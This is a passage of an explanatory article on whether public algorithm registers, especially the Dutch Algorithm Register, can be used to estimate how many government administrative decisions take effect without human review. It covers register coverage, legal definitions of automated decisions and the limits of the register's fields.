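# Using public-sector algorithm registers to estimate how many government decisions are made without human review

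## What algorithm registers are and why they are considered as data

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms and AI systems that government bodies use, filled in by the bodies themselves or compiled by a central office. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first two in September 2020, and several national governments, including those of the Netherlands, Britain and Canada, now keep their own. Some registers describe what officials still do once a system is running, and the lists grow from year to year. They may therefore help estimate how many government decisions take effect without an official having looked at the case, which is hard to find out any other way.

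### Decisions and records

An administrative decision is a decision by a public body that settles a person's or company's rights, duties or benefits, such as a traffic fine, a visa or a housing allowance. An algorithm is a series of commands that a computer follows step by step. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022) gives the example of Sandra, a tenant who applies for rent allowance, as thousands of people in the Netherlands do every day, and whose entitlement an algorithm checks. It also mentions an algorithm that matches a licence plate to an address so that a traffic fine reaches the right house. This second algorithm helps deliver the fine but does not decide whether to impose it. Both algorithms could appear in a register, so a count of entries is not a count of decisions, or even of algorithms that help make them.

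Dutch law doesn't distinguish between the two either. In *Netherlands*, a chapter on Dutch administrative law, Verboeket and van den Brink (2026) found no national act that defines an automated administrative decision, only policy documents that use their own definitions and categories.

A record is one entry in a register and usually describes one system at one organisation. The table below is a shortened version of *Sanctions*, a record from the Dutch Algorithm Register. In that record, the Sociale Verzekeringsbank (SVB), the agency responsible for state pensions and child benefit, describes how it handles fines.

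| Field | What SVB entered (shortened, from the English translation) |
|---|---|
| Description | Follows rules to apply penalty legislation automatically "as much as possible" |
| Status | In use |
| Begin date | Empty |
| Legal basis | The pension, benefit and remigration laws |
| Human intervention | If the algorithm cannot process a benefit application automatically, the process stops and employees take over the file |
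| Technical design | Decision tree; a tool that helps staff assess whether to impose a penalty, and how large |
| Last change | 28 October 2024 |

The record does not make clear whether an official looks at each fine. The description stresses automation, while the technical section describes staff using a tool. The human-intervention text is mostly about benefit applications and barely mentions fines. *Algorithms relating to fines and administrative sanctions*, on SVB's own website, describes a decision tool that staff use to determine whether to fine someone. This suggests that an official does decide, which may well be the better reading, but the register alone is not enough to confirm it. The record also has no field for the number of fines SVB imposes.

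In its *Sampler* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch Legal Aid Board describes a procedure, in use since 2009, that automatically grants applications for subsidised legal aid and checks a random selection afterwards. Human review here means that an official examines an individual case and can change the outcome before it takes effect, so these later checks don't count. Another of the board's entries covers a system that grants some applications automatically and passes the rest to an employee to handle manually. A single record can therefore cover both reviewed and unreviewed decisions, and readers have to look elsewhere for the proportion of each.

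### From two cities to national lists

In *Public AI Registers*, Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio (2020) set out the idea behind the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers. They described a register as a window into the AI systems a government organisation uses and a channel for residents to send feedback on them. They believed no government had put the concept into practice before, though they credited two civil society groups, AlgorithmWatch and Access Now, with suggesting something similar that summer.

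Governments were facing criticism over their use of algorithms when Amsterdam and Helsinki launched their registers. VentureBeat's *Amsterdam and Helsinki launch algorithm registries to bring transparency* reported the launch alongside a Dutch court's order to stop using SyRI, a government fraud-detection program, and British protests over an algorithm that had marked down pupils from poorer households. In the larger Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly labelled thousands of parents fraudsters between 2004 and 2019, using dual nationality as one indicator of fraud risk. When the Dutch Data Protection Authority took on the job of monitoring algorithms, its head, Aleid Wolfsen, cited the scandal as an example in DutchNews' *‘Dangerous’ algorithms to be monitored by data protection watchdog* (2023). The transparency group Open State complained in its *Algoritmetransparantie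 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024) that the national register was filling too slowly, and gave the discrimination scandals of recent years as background.

National lists soon followed those of the two cities. In December 2020 a US executive order told each federal agency to prepare an inventory of its non-classified uses of AI. French agencies had been meeting to work out practical guidance, and the Open Government Partnership's *Building Public Algorithm Registers* dates the first version to February 2021. Its designers weighed transparency against the staff time that agencies could spare, a trade-off that probably shapes every register. The United Kingdom launched its recording standard in 2021. The Dutch national register, the Algoritmeregister, opened in December 2022 with 109 algorithms from 14 organisations. By April 2026 it held more than 1,300 from over 500 organisations, according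 to Digital Government's *Algorithms*, a Dutch government news page.

Counts of algorithm registers vary with the source and what it counts as a register. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a count of 34 registers in the European Union, from *Making Algorithm Registers Work for Meaningful Transparency* (Pénicaud, 2025). It also cites a count of 69 active repositories worldwide, from a 2024 mapping for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. The final version of that mapping, in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024), raised the figure to 75.

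Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found 37 of the 75 repositories in the United States, largely because federal agencies there publish their own inventories, and another 14 in the Netherlands. Their full list of 83, which includes repositories under construction or already closed, also has 13 made by universities, civil society groups or private organisations. These can be useful as a check on the official ones.

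The OECD surveyed the governments of its member countries, most of which are rich. *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of the 36 that took part use AI in at least one area of government, but only three (Australia, Canada and Estonia) have a central repository of AI uses to which agencies must contribute. Ten more have one with optional contributions. These repositories may be internal to government, so they are not a count of public registers, which six countries reported having (Canada, Estonia, France, Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom). The survey covers 2023 and 2024 and excludes Germany and the United States, the country with the most inventories. Still, no plausible correction would close the gap between 35 and three.

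### Lists written for citizens

Algorithm registers were not designed to produce statistics. The Dutch Algorithm Register has seven stated goals, including raising trust in government, strengthening the position of citizens and companies, and making decisions easier to explain. None of them is to measure how much the government automates. The Amsterdam and Helsinki white paper by Haataja and colleagues proposes that each entry cover, among other things, the system's purpose, its data, its risks and how people stay in control of it. Entries would also state who the system affects, but not how many cases it handles.

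Those questions are reasonable for a resident who wants to understand one system. Someone asking about a refused allowance gains little from knowing how many other files the same program handled, but an estimate of how many decisions go unreviewed needs that count, and it is missing. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena came across the same gap when they compared the repositories with a list of things a government could disclose about a system. For 11 items, they found no example anywhere. One of the 11 was whether officials revoke or annul decisions made with the system, which would have been about the best available evidence that human review changes anything.

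*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, with 8,368 records covering 72 countries. It distinguishes structural omission, where the register has no field for the information, from reporting omission, where an organisation leaves an existing field empty. SVB's record has both, because SVB left the begin date empty and the register has no field for the number of fines. Better compliance would eventually fill in the dates, but it would never supply the number of fines. Das and Guha advise treating registers as products of particular reporting arrangements, not as censuses of government AI.

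Registers may not serve even their intended readers. Peljto and colleagues cite an empirical study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen in which Dutch oversight bodies and watchdog groups found the published information of limited use. Nieuwenhuizen also found that filling in a record makes civil servants think about whether the system is justified and what its legal basis is. This benefits the organisation but leaves little trace in the public text.

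### Why anyone wants the series, and what stands in the way

Using the registers for measurement is therefore opportunistic, but the measurement is needed. Administrative lawyers need to know what share of contested decisions no official ever considered, and auditors and regulators can inspect only the automation they know about. The measurement would also be useful for research. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over institutions, including the state, through many small transfers of work and judgement to AI. A rising share of unreviewed decisions would be one of the few countable signs of this in government, although a flat share wouldn't refute the argument, since officials can keep signing decisions they have stopped thinking about.

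Registers are an attractive source because they are public and already exist. However, the organisations that run the systems also write the records, and Peljto and colleagues point out that registers typically require no independent verification. Even without lying, an agency can give a misleading picture by choosing the wording it finds most comfortable, such as saying that a system "helps our staff" rather than "decides".

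Registers can also have low coverage, meaning that they list only a small proportion of the systems in use. In 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki together had more than thirty AI projects under way, and The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers* named eight systems in the two registers. As a rough illustration, that is about a quarter of the projects, though coverage depends on how many of them were already in use. Open State put the Dutch national register, two years after its launch, at 2% of the government's estimated impactful algorithms. That estimated total could be well off, but it would have to be 25 times too high for the register to hold even half of them. Registers covering the same government can also disagree. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found four systems in Amsterdam's own register and 41 records from Amsterdam in the national one, but only two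 of the four systems appeared in both.

Low coverage is a problem because the registered systems are not a fair sample of the rest. They are subject to selection bias, meaning that the systems agencies register differ systematically from those they leave out. Helsinki's first entries were four chatbots and a program for managing the city library's collection, none of which obviously makes administrative decisions. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, whose critique Peljto and colleagues summarise, argued that the two cities had registered mostly uncontentious uses and excluded sensitive ones such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. If that is right, the early registers had the least coverage in the area where the childcare benefits scandal had happened. Whole organisations can be missing too. In Nieuwenhuizen's study, more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing,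 and there is no particular reason to think that they automate in the same way as those that had registered systems.

All of this also changes over time, which makes trends hard to estimate. The Dutch register grew about twelvefold between December 2022 and April 2026, but the Legal Aid Board's sampler had been granting applications for about thirteen years before the national register existed. Adding its record made the register one entry longer without changing the number of automatic decisions in the Netherlands.

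Algorithm registers contain several thousand descriptions written for citizens, mostly by the agencies concerned. They cover an unknown and probably unrepresentative part of the algorithms that governments run. Can anyone use them to estimate the share of administrative decisions made without human review, and to tell whether that share is rising?

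## Defining the share of decisions made without human review

The quantity to estimate is the unreviewed share, which is the number of administrative decisions made without human review in a period, divided by all administrative decisions in that period. Registers describe systems, so an estimate that starts from them has to add up the systems one at a time:

S(t) = [ Σ v(i,t) × a(i,t) ] ÷ V(t)

Here t is a period, usually a calendar year, and Σ sums over every system i in use during that period. The decision volume, v(i,t), is the number of decisions that pass through system i, and a(i,t) is the fraction of those decisions, between 0 and 1, that become final without human review. Their product is the number of unreviewed decisions from that system. V(t) is the total number of administrative decisions in the period, including those that officials make without an algorithm. The formula assumes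 that an official looks at every case that no system handles, which seems safe for most offices.

### Choices behind each term

It is unclear what counts as one system. A benefits office that uses one program to work out an applicant's income, another to set the allowance and a third to write the letter could register them as one system or as three. Peljto and colleagues cite an argument by Murad (2021) that disclosure should cover the decision-making system as a whole, not the algorithm in a narrow technical sense. Registering the whole system also helps when applying the formula, because separate entries can lead to double counting. If 100,000 allowances pass through both the income program and the allowance program, and no official reviews either step, adding the two entries gives 200,000 unreviewed decisions when there were only 100,000. The simplest remedy is to count each decision under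 the system that produces the final outcome and to treat all earlier steps as preparation.

Counting decisions also requires a fixed unit. A monthly pension could count as one decision or twelve. Either works, as long as v and V use the same unit and it doesn't change from year to year.

The fraction a depends on how an office works as much as on its software. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), until recently Britain's data protection regulator, describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs up one candidate's score and profile but rejects another with a click because the score is low. Only the first decision had meaningful human involvement, although a human acted on both candidates in the same process. Public offices can work this way too, so a yes-or-no label for the whole system would hide such differences. The fraction can also rise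 without any new software. If an office raises the limit for automatic settlement from €200 to €500, more claims are settled without human review, but the system's record in the register may not change.

V is the share of all government decisions that are made without human review. Dividing only by the decisions that pass through registered systems, because those are the ones with records, would measure how automated that part of government is.

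### An example with ten systems

This example uses invented figures, chosen to be extreme. A government makes 2 million decisions in a year. One system issues 1.8 million fines without human review. Nine other systems each advise officials on 10,000 decisions, all of which the officials review. The remaining 110,000 decisions involve no system.

| Source of decisions | Decisions | Fraction unreviewed (a) | Unreviewed decisions |
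|---|---|---|---|
| One system that issues fines | 1,800,000 | 1 | 1,800,000 |
| Nine systems that advise officials | 90,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Officials working without a system | 110,000 | – | 0 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | | 1,800,000 |

If one system in ten works without human review but that system makes 90% of the decisions, counting records would put the share of unreviewed decisions at 10%, and nothing in the register would reveal the error.

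Trends can mislead in the same way. Suppose the government adds ten more advisory systems, which take over 100,000 of the decisions that officials used to make unaided. The proportion of systems without review falls from 10% to 5%, so the government appears more careful, but the unreviewed share of decisions stays at 90%. Omissions from the register can also distort the estimate. If the register of the original ten systems omits the fines system, an estimate from the other nine records gives an unreviewed share of zero. A register that covers 90% of systems could therefore be nearly useless for estimating the unreviewed share, because the missing system may make most of the decisions.

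One weakness of the share is that it weights every decision equally, so a parking fine counts as much as a refused asylum claim. If the police in the example put up more cameras and issue 2.7 million fines, the total rises to 2.9 million decisions and the unreviewed share to about 93%, even though no office has changed how it makes decisions. Calculating the share separately for fines, benefits, permits and so on removes most of this problem. The separate figures are also more useful to lawyers and auditors, who will rarely care about the average across all government decisions.

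### Four arrangements of people and systems

The value of *a* depends mainly on how an office divides work between officials and software. In the simplest arrangement, the software decides every case, so *a* is 1. Officials may hear objections, but only after the decision has taken effect.

More often, probably, the system decides routine cases and passes the exceptions to officials. The Dutch government's *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*, a discussion paper on algorithmic decisions and administrative law, mentions that the Dutch driving-test agency, CBR, automates some of its decisions to certify drivers as medically fit. As described, the automation covers approvals only. A high value of *a* would then mean that many healthy drivers got a quick answer, and no driver would have lost a licence without an official looking at the file. An estimate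 that separates favourable decisions from unfavourable ones would make this clear.

For this mixed arrangement, *a* can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and people outside the agency can seldom determine its value. Collecting decision letters wouldn't help much. The same paper reports that the pensions agency SVB uses algorithms to establish entitlements but does not explicitly mention them in its letters.

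In other offices the system recommends an outcome and an official decides, so a is nominally 0. UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, told the government that using algorithms is not the same as deciding automatically. Under the definition used here, an official who only passes on the system's answer has not reviewed the case. Determining whether officials really examine the cases they sign is a separate, hard problem.

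Finally, a system may only select or rank cases for attention. SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection program that a court stopped, produced reports on people who might be committing fraud, and any decision about them came later, if at all. Such a system makes no unreviewed decisions itself, but it can determine which cases a person reviews. Suppose that a tax office ranks returns by risk, officials check the riskiest 5%, and another program issues assessments for the rest. The other 95% are unreviewed decisions, and they belong in the total under the program that issues the assessments. Including them under the ranking program as well would count them twice. But an estimator who found only the ranking program in a register, and recorded no unreviewed decisions for it, would miss nearly all the unreviewed decisions in that office.

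### Where the law draws the line

Legal definitions differ, and none quite matches the share of decisions made without human review, although using one instead would be convenient because agencies already have to apply it.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads it as a prohibition with exceptions, for instance where national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA ruling, the court listed three conditions that must all hold: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The article protects only natural persons, so it does not cover the automatic refusal of a company's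 permit. Something other than an administrative decision, such as a credit score, can also have a "similarly significant" effect.

The case was about such a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had passed negative information about a woman to a lender, which refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the German court had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases where the score was poor. The judges reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would escape the rules and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

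Under the SCHUFA ruling, when a government buys or borrows risk scores, some decisions signed by an official would count as automated, even if the system only recommends and the official decides. It is less certain how far the ruling applies when a single agency both produces the score and makes the decision, because the judgment depended on there being three parties. An estimate of the automated share based on SCHUFA would be higher than one based on human review, since an official can rely heavily on a score and still examine the case.

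According to the Dutch government, the national implementing act lifts Article 22's prohibition for automated decisions that involve no profiling and are necessary for a legal duty or a task in the public interest. (Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their health or reliability.) Many routine decisions about fines and benefits presumably qualify. These decisions are still automated, so a Dutch agency's compliance with Article 22 is not evidence that its officials review the files.

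Article 22 of the GDPR may itself change. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed their position on a wider revision of the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, an earlier draft of the governments' compromise already no longer included a proposal to weaken Article 22. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

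Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose provisions on this point have been fully in force since 5 February 2026, now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Under the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human should consider the relevant data, understand the system and have the authority to change the outcome, and the review must happen before the decision applies to the person. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave the other cases unchecked. Most of this agrees with the definition of human review used here. The ICO also says organisations should keep a record of how the human was involved. If they do, those records would be a far better source for *a* than any register.

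The ICO's guidance on automated decisions isn't final, though. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the regulator's 13 November report on online advertising, still described the guidance as forthcoming. The Act also has more than one test. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so a decision doesn't qualify if someone had that opportunity but didn't use it. Ministers can also make regulations, which Parliament must approve, declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A data series based on the legal definition could then change suddenly even if officials worked exactly as before.

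Canada uses a broader definition, under which a system that only helps an official still counts as an automated decision system. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019), in its April 2023 version, applies whether a system makes an administrative decision itself or only produces "a related assessment" of the person concerned. Departments must tell people when a system makes a decision "in whole or in part", and the amount of human intervention a system must allow for depends on its score in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a mandatory risk questionnaire. This broad definition is sensible for managing risk, but it means a list of Canadian automated decision systems can include systems that don't decide alone.

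The Dutch Council of State, which advises on legislation and is also a high administrative court, draws the distinction that comes closest to defining the share of decisions made without human review. According to the Dutch government's summary, the Council separates situations in which an algorithm wholly or partly determines the content of a decision with no human intervention from all others, in which the algorithm advises. An advisory algorithm may supply all the information an official needs, information on one aspect of the decision, or only descriptions and predictions that may never lead to a decision. Because the categories describe situations rather than types of system, the same program can fall into one category for a simple application and another for a difficult one. The categories give little guidance on how much human intervention is enough.

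The table compares what each text treats as automated, assuming that the decision affects someone significantly.

| | System decides every case | System decides routine cases | System recommends | System selects or ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Yes | Routine cases only | If the decision-maker draws strongly on the result | If selection itself has a significant effect |
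| UK Act (general test) | Yes | Routine cases only | If no human is meaningfully involved | If selection itself has a significant effect and no human is meaningfully involved |
| Canadian directive | Yes | Yes, the whole system | Yes | Yes, if it amounts to an assessment of a client |
| Council of State, no human intervention | Yes | Routine cases only | No | No |

Someone using these texts as evidence has to translate each one back into the definition of human review.

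### Simple rules and artificial intelligence

It is still unclear whether simple software belongs in the count. A program that issues a fine whenever a camera records a car above the speed limit applies an "if this, then that" rule and learns nothing from data. Research for an earlier Dutch cabinet found that public bodies mainly used rule-based algorithms like this, in which the rules and a person's data together determine the decision or contribute heavily to it. Systems that learn from examples were spreading in care, infrastructure, policing and supervision, but the Dutch government reported that systems that continue to learn on their own were either not in use or still being piloted.

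Simple programs could reasonably be left out, because legislators chose the speed limit and the amount of the fine, and the computer adds no judgement of its own. The ICO's draft leans towards this view. It suggests that a decision involves some evaluation of personal information and not just the application of a rule that a human has already set, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards it accepts. The draft is less clear about government. It lists penalties, tax liabilities and benefits as having legal effects, and in *What is ADM?* (2026) the ICO says that automated decision-making need not involve AI or complex algorithms. But its worked example of an automated benefit involves profiling, so it is unclear whether applying a plain eligibility rule counts as a decision.

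It is better to include rule-based decisions in the unreviewed share. Even when the rule is beyond dispute, the camera may have misread the plate or the income on file may be two years old, and an official looking at the case might catch such errors. Rule-based systems can also be very complex. The Dutch government notes that mistakes in mass decision-making can affect much larger groups and go unnoticed for a long time. In the example with ten systems, leaving out the fines would lower the share from 90% to zero, wrongly implying that an official had looked at every case.

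Many registers nonetheless cover only AI, so their coverage depends on how AI is defined. According to Peljto and colleagues, the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. In guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission excluded linear and logistic regression from the definition, although both are standard ways of learning a score from data, and included expert systems, although these often run on rules that people wrote. The Commission conceded that no exhaustive list was possible. Pénicaud has warned that if the definition excludes rule-based automation, programs that score people or determine eligibility could be missing from the EU's database and from any national register that adopts the same wording.

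Splitting the formula's sum over systems into two parts avoids the argument. One part covers systems with hand-written rules and the other covers systems that learned from data, both divided by the same V. If the fines program in the example uses written rules, the rule-based part is 90% and the learned part is zero. If the nine advisory systems all learned from data and their officials stop reviewing, the learned part rises from zero to 4.5%, while the total only rises from 90% to 94.5%. Someone interested in appeals would want the total, and someone worried about handing judgement to AI would want the learned part. The Dutch government began using computers to carry out legislation in the 1960s, so much of the rule-based part is probably older than any register, and a recent change may be easier to see in the learned part.

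## The Dutch Algorithm Register: what it collects and leaves out

Estimating the share of decisions made without human review requires knowing when each system was in use, how many decisions it was used for and what fraction of them no official reviewed. The Dutch Algorithm Register has optional fields for the dates and a text field about human intervention, but no field for the number of decisions. The value of the dates and text for an estimate depends on who writes them and what instructions they follow.

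### Who publishes, and in which categories

The Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties) runs the register, but each organisation writes its own records. Publishers include ministries and their agencies, municipalities, provinces and water boards. In a progress letter to parliament of 18 December 2025, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the ministry counted 1,214 records from 300 organisations, while 500 organisations had an account. The ministry explained that those without a record might be preparing one or might not use any relevant algorithms.

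Digital Government's figure of over 500 organisations for April 2026 is probably also a count of accounts, because otherwise some 200 organisations would have had to publish for the first time within four months. Treating it as the number of publishers would greatly overstate how much of the government takes part.

Every record belongs to one of three publication categories. High-risk AI systems are those that the EU's AI Act defines as high-risk. Impactful algorithms are others that substantially affect people, for example by influencing decisions about them. Everything else goes under "other algorithms". In December 2025 the register held 31 high-risk AI systems, 572 impactful algorithms and 611 others, so the organisations themselves did not class about half of the entries as high-risk or impactful. AI that isn't high-risk belongs in one of the other two categories, so 31 is not the total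 number of AI systems in the register.

Algorithms outside the Algorithm Register's "other" category can't all be counted as automated decisions. The categories give some indication of how much harm a system could do, but very little of whether a person or the system decides. In April 2026 the "impactful algorithms" category included a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant for office staff and an analysis of satellite data to prevent radio interference, neither of which appears to make administrative decisions. It also included software that checks residents' online requests to their municipality, which might make such decisions. One of the high-risk records described a matching system that gives recommendations to recruiters.

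The mix of records also affects how to interpret the register's growth, because secure-email programs make it longer without adding unreviewed decisions. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, or AP) reports in *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) that almost 20% of the algorithms registered or updated between June and December 2025 were for secure email or for anonymising documents, while 15% were for core municipal tasks in social services and care. The AP welcomed some more consequential additions, such as two police systems and a tool that predicts whether young sex offenders will reoffend. The old complaint that registers list only harmless systems is therefore less true of the national register than it was of the first two cities' registers.

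Shared software also adds records, because a record can cover only one organisation. A program that 50 municipalities use needs 50 records. In May 2025 the Algorithm Register listed four consecutive records for anonymisation software with identical descriptions, all last changed within 13 minutes of each other. Presumably someone was entering the same product for several organisations. Keeping a separate record for each organisation inflates any count of distinct systems, but it suits the formula, because two municipalities can use the same permit software and review very different fractions of its decisions.

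### What a record contains

The fields come from the ministry's publication standard, *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), which gives instructions for each field and a model answer for most. The ministry encourages organisations to fill in every field, but the website rejects a record only if one of six visible fields is empty: the name, short description, organisation, status, contact details or publication category. Nearly all the other fields an estimator would want are optional.

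| Field | Rule | Use in an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Required: in development, in use or out of use | Shows whether the system is running now |
| Begin and end dates | Optional; month and year | Place the system in a period |
| Human intervention | Optional; free text of up to 2,500 characters | Main evidence for the fraction unreviewed |
| Technical design | Optional; free text of up to 5,000 characters, which should say whether the algorithm is self-learning | Helps separate written rules from learned models |
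| Legal basis | Optional; free text of up to 2,500 characters | Helps identify the decisions involved |
| Decision volume | No field | None |

If an organisation leaves the human-intervention field empty, the website displays a notice that the field is not filled in. A reader still can't tell whether the cases go unreviewed or the organisation just didn't describe the review. The register has no field for the number of cases an algorithm handles. An agency could include that number in the "purpose and impact" field, where it explains how citizens and companies come into contact with the algorithm, but it isn't instructed to. The model answer for that field, about traffic lights, mentions shorter waiting times but gives no figures.

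The begin date is the month in which the organisation started using the algorithm, so in principle someone could use it to reconstruct the years before the register existed. But organisations don't have to list systems that are still in development or that they have retired. Suppose the government ran ten systems without human review in both 2018 and 2026, having replaced five of them in between. If agencies register only the current ten, a count by begin date would show an increase from five to ten, even though the actual number stayed at ten.

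The register also has no field for the date when human review of a system's results changes. If an office started using a program in 2015 and stopped reviewing its results in 2023, the begin date would still be 2015. The agency would have to rewrite the human-intervention text, and a reader who saw only the new version would assume it had applied since 2015.

The standard has also changed. Version 1.0 moved the question of whether an algorithm is self-learning from a separate field into the technical text. It also dropped a national identification number, which might have helped link records across snapshots, and revised the instructions for human intervention. The ministry's schema field distinguishes four versions of the standard, from 0.3.0 to 1.0.0. Two agencies with the same working methods may have written different texts because they followed different instructions.

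### What agencies write about human intervention

The interior ministry tells agencies to describe how people use the algorithm's results and how they check and adjust them, or could do so. The word "could" makes the answers hard to use for measuring human review, because an agency can truthfully say that employees are able to correct the outcome whether its staff check every case or have never checked one.

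Agencies should also state when there is no human intervention or when none is needed. The ministry's example is a smart search in a large database, where usually nobody checks whether the results are right. This is an easy case to disclose, because a search seldom determines anyone's rights. The ministry provides no sample wording for an agency that issues fines automatically.

The model answer for the field describes traffic lights in an invented municipality. An employee could turn lights green by hand if the algorithm makes mistakes, and there is round-the-clock supervision outside office hours. This is sensible for traffic lights, but it is not human review under the definition used here, because nobody examines an individual case before the result takes effect. An agency that followed this example for housing allowances would write that staff monitor the system and can correct errors,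 which a hurried reader might well count as review.

Real answers have similar gaps. The human-intervention text in SVB's *Sanctions* record is mostly about benefit applications, perhaps because SVB reused wording from a record about benefits. It describes only the applications that the algorithm cannot process. A reader can infer that the others go through without an employee, but SVB doesn't say so or say how many there are. Although the field is filled in, the fraction of fines issued without human review could still be anything from 0 to 1.

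The Legal Aid Board's record of its mixed system is more useful because it covers both the applications granted automatically and those that go to an employee. It also suggests that all the unreviewed decisions are favourable. The record doesn't give the number of applications on each route, so little more can be learned from it.

One of the May 2025 records in the Algorithm Register describes a scan car, which uses a camera and image recognition to check parked cars. Its short description doesn't say whether an official looks at each photograph before a fine goes out, so the fraction of fines issued without human review could be close to 0 or close to 1. This uncertainty can have a large effect on an estimate of the total because scan cars can check many vehicles.

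The publication standard uses a scan car to show how an agency might weigh advantages against disadvantages. According to the standard, checking more vehicles than people could in the same time justifies a higher chance of a wrong fine, and citizens can always object. In this example, a person gets involved only after the fine is issued, and only if the driver objects.

Another record from the same month is for a tool that uses findings from the departure procedure to rate as high, medium or low the chance that a foreign national can be shown to have left the country. Officials presumably decide what to do with the rating, but the description includes no resulting decision, so anyone making an estimate couldn't tell which decisions to count.

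A parliamentary motion also asked the government to explain where the register shows compliance with the AP's reading of Article 22 of the GDPR. According to the AP, a person must always have real influence on important decisions after an automated risk selection. In its December 2025 letter, the interior ministry pointed to the human-intervention field and added that organisations are responsible for keeping their records correct and complete. But the field's instructions do not mention real influence, so an agency could follow them fully without showing that it meets the requirement.

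Some agencies may not know whether a human intervenes in their own algorithmic processes. The Dutch tax administration uses more than a hundred algorithmic selection models, for instance to choose tax returns for further checks. The AP investigated them in 2025 and reported that for some of the models it was not known whether any human intervention took place. Making the register's field on human intervention compulsory would not help in such cases, because the agency would have to guess. A guess is arguably worse than a blank, because an estimator can at least see that a blank means missing information.

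### Why registration is still not a legal duty

No law requires Dutch organisations to publish in the register. In a letter to parliament of 9 September 2025, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), State Secretary E. van Marum wrote that the time was not right for a legal duty to do so.

The case against a duty to register algorithms is mostly practical. After exploring the options and discussing them with a broad group of government bodies, officials advised in *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (2025) that a duty would slow things down, take a lot of time and money, and require a costly system of supervision. The note doesn't explain the delay, but organisations might well wait for the law before registering anything more. Even under the voluntary arrangement, the health ministry, Ministerie van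 VWS (2025), expected extra administrative work from listing, submitting and maintaining its algorithms. It wanted to refer to algorithms that were already public, such as those on Covid and nitrogen, instead of registering them twice.

Van Marum, the state secretary, also argued that the register was growing anyway, from 675 algorithms at the start of 2025 to 1,000 by September. He preferred to develop the Algoritmekader, the government's guidance on responsible use of algorithms, into norms that an independent IT auditor can check. An organisation's board would then account for the audit to its elected council or equivalent, and regulators would base their supervision on this.

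The AP wants registration to become mandatory soon. It notes that the government's promises about the register, including the plan to make it compulsory, go back to 2022, and that many municipalities still haven't registered a single algorithm. It also compared the register with an inventory of 370 algorithms that ministries had made for the AI Act. The register held 199 algorithms from central government in July 2025 and 232 in November. Because the register also covers algorithms that aren't AI, the real gap could be wider than the difference between these totals. Other estimates of coverage are far lower. Members of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, cited a Court of Audit figure of 5% for high-risk systems, and Open State arrived at 2% for impactful algorithms.

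The AP has the better argument on coverage. When registration is voluntary, the organisations with the most awkward answers have the most reason to wait, and growth in the number of records doesn't show that they are joining. But the ministry has a point about supervision. Van Marum wrote that complete and correct registration depends on it, and a duty to register without supervision could easily produce hundreds of hasty records modelled on the traffic lights. Even a well-supervised duty would not supply decision volumes unless the ministry added a field for them.

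In the meantime, the government relies on agreements and deadlines. According to a planning letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, an organisation usually lists all its algorithms, determines their risk class and then decides which ones to register, with high-risk AI first. Ministries agreed to register all their high-risk AI by the end of 2025. Tools for risk selection, most of which count as impactful algorithms, are to follow by the end of 2026, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), a letter to parliament of 10 July. If the number of records for these tools rises sharply around then, the deadline is the most likely reason.

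Under the July letter, agencies may still withhold details that fraudsters could misuse, such as selection criteria. The interior ministry wrote on 14 November 2025 that organisations must be able to justify any exemption they claim. Withholding selection criteria is often reasonable, but a fraudster seems unlikely to benefit from learning that an official reads the file, so this exemption should rarely be a reason to leave the human-intervention field empty.

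### How good the records are

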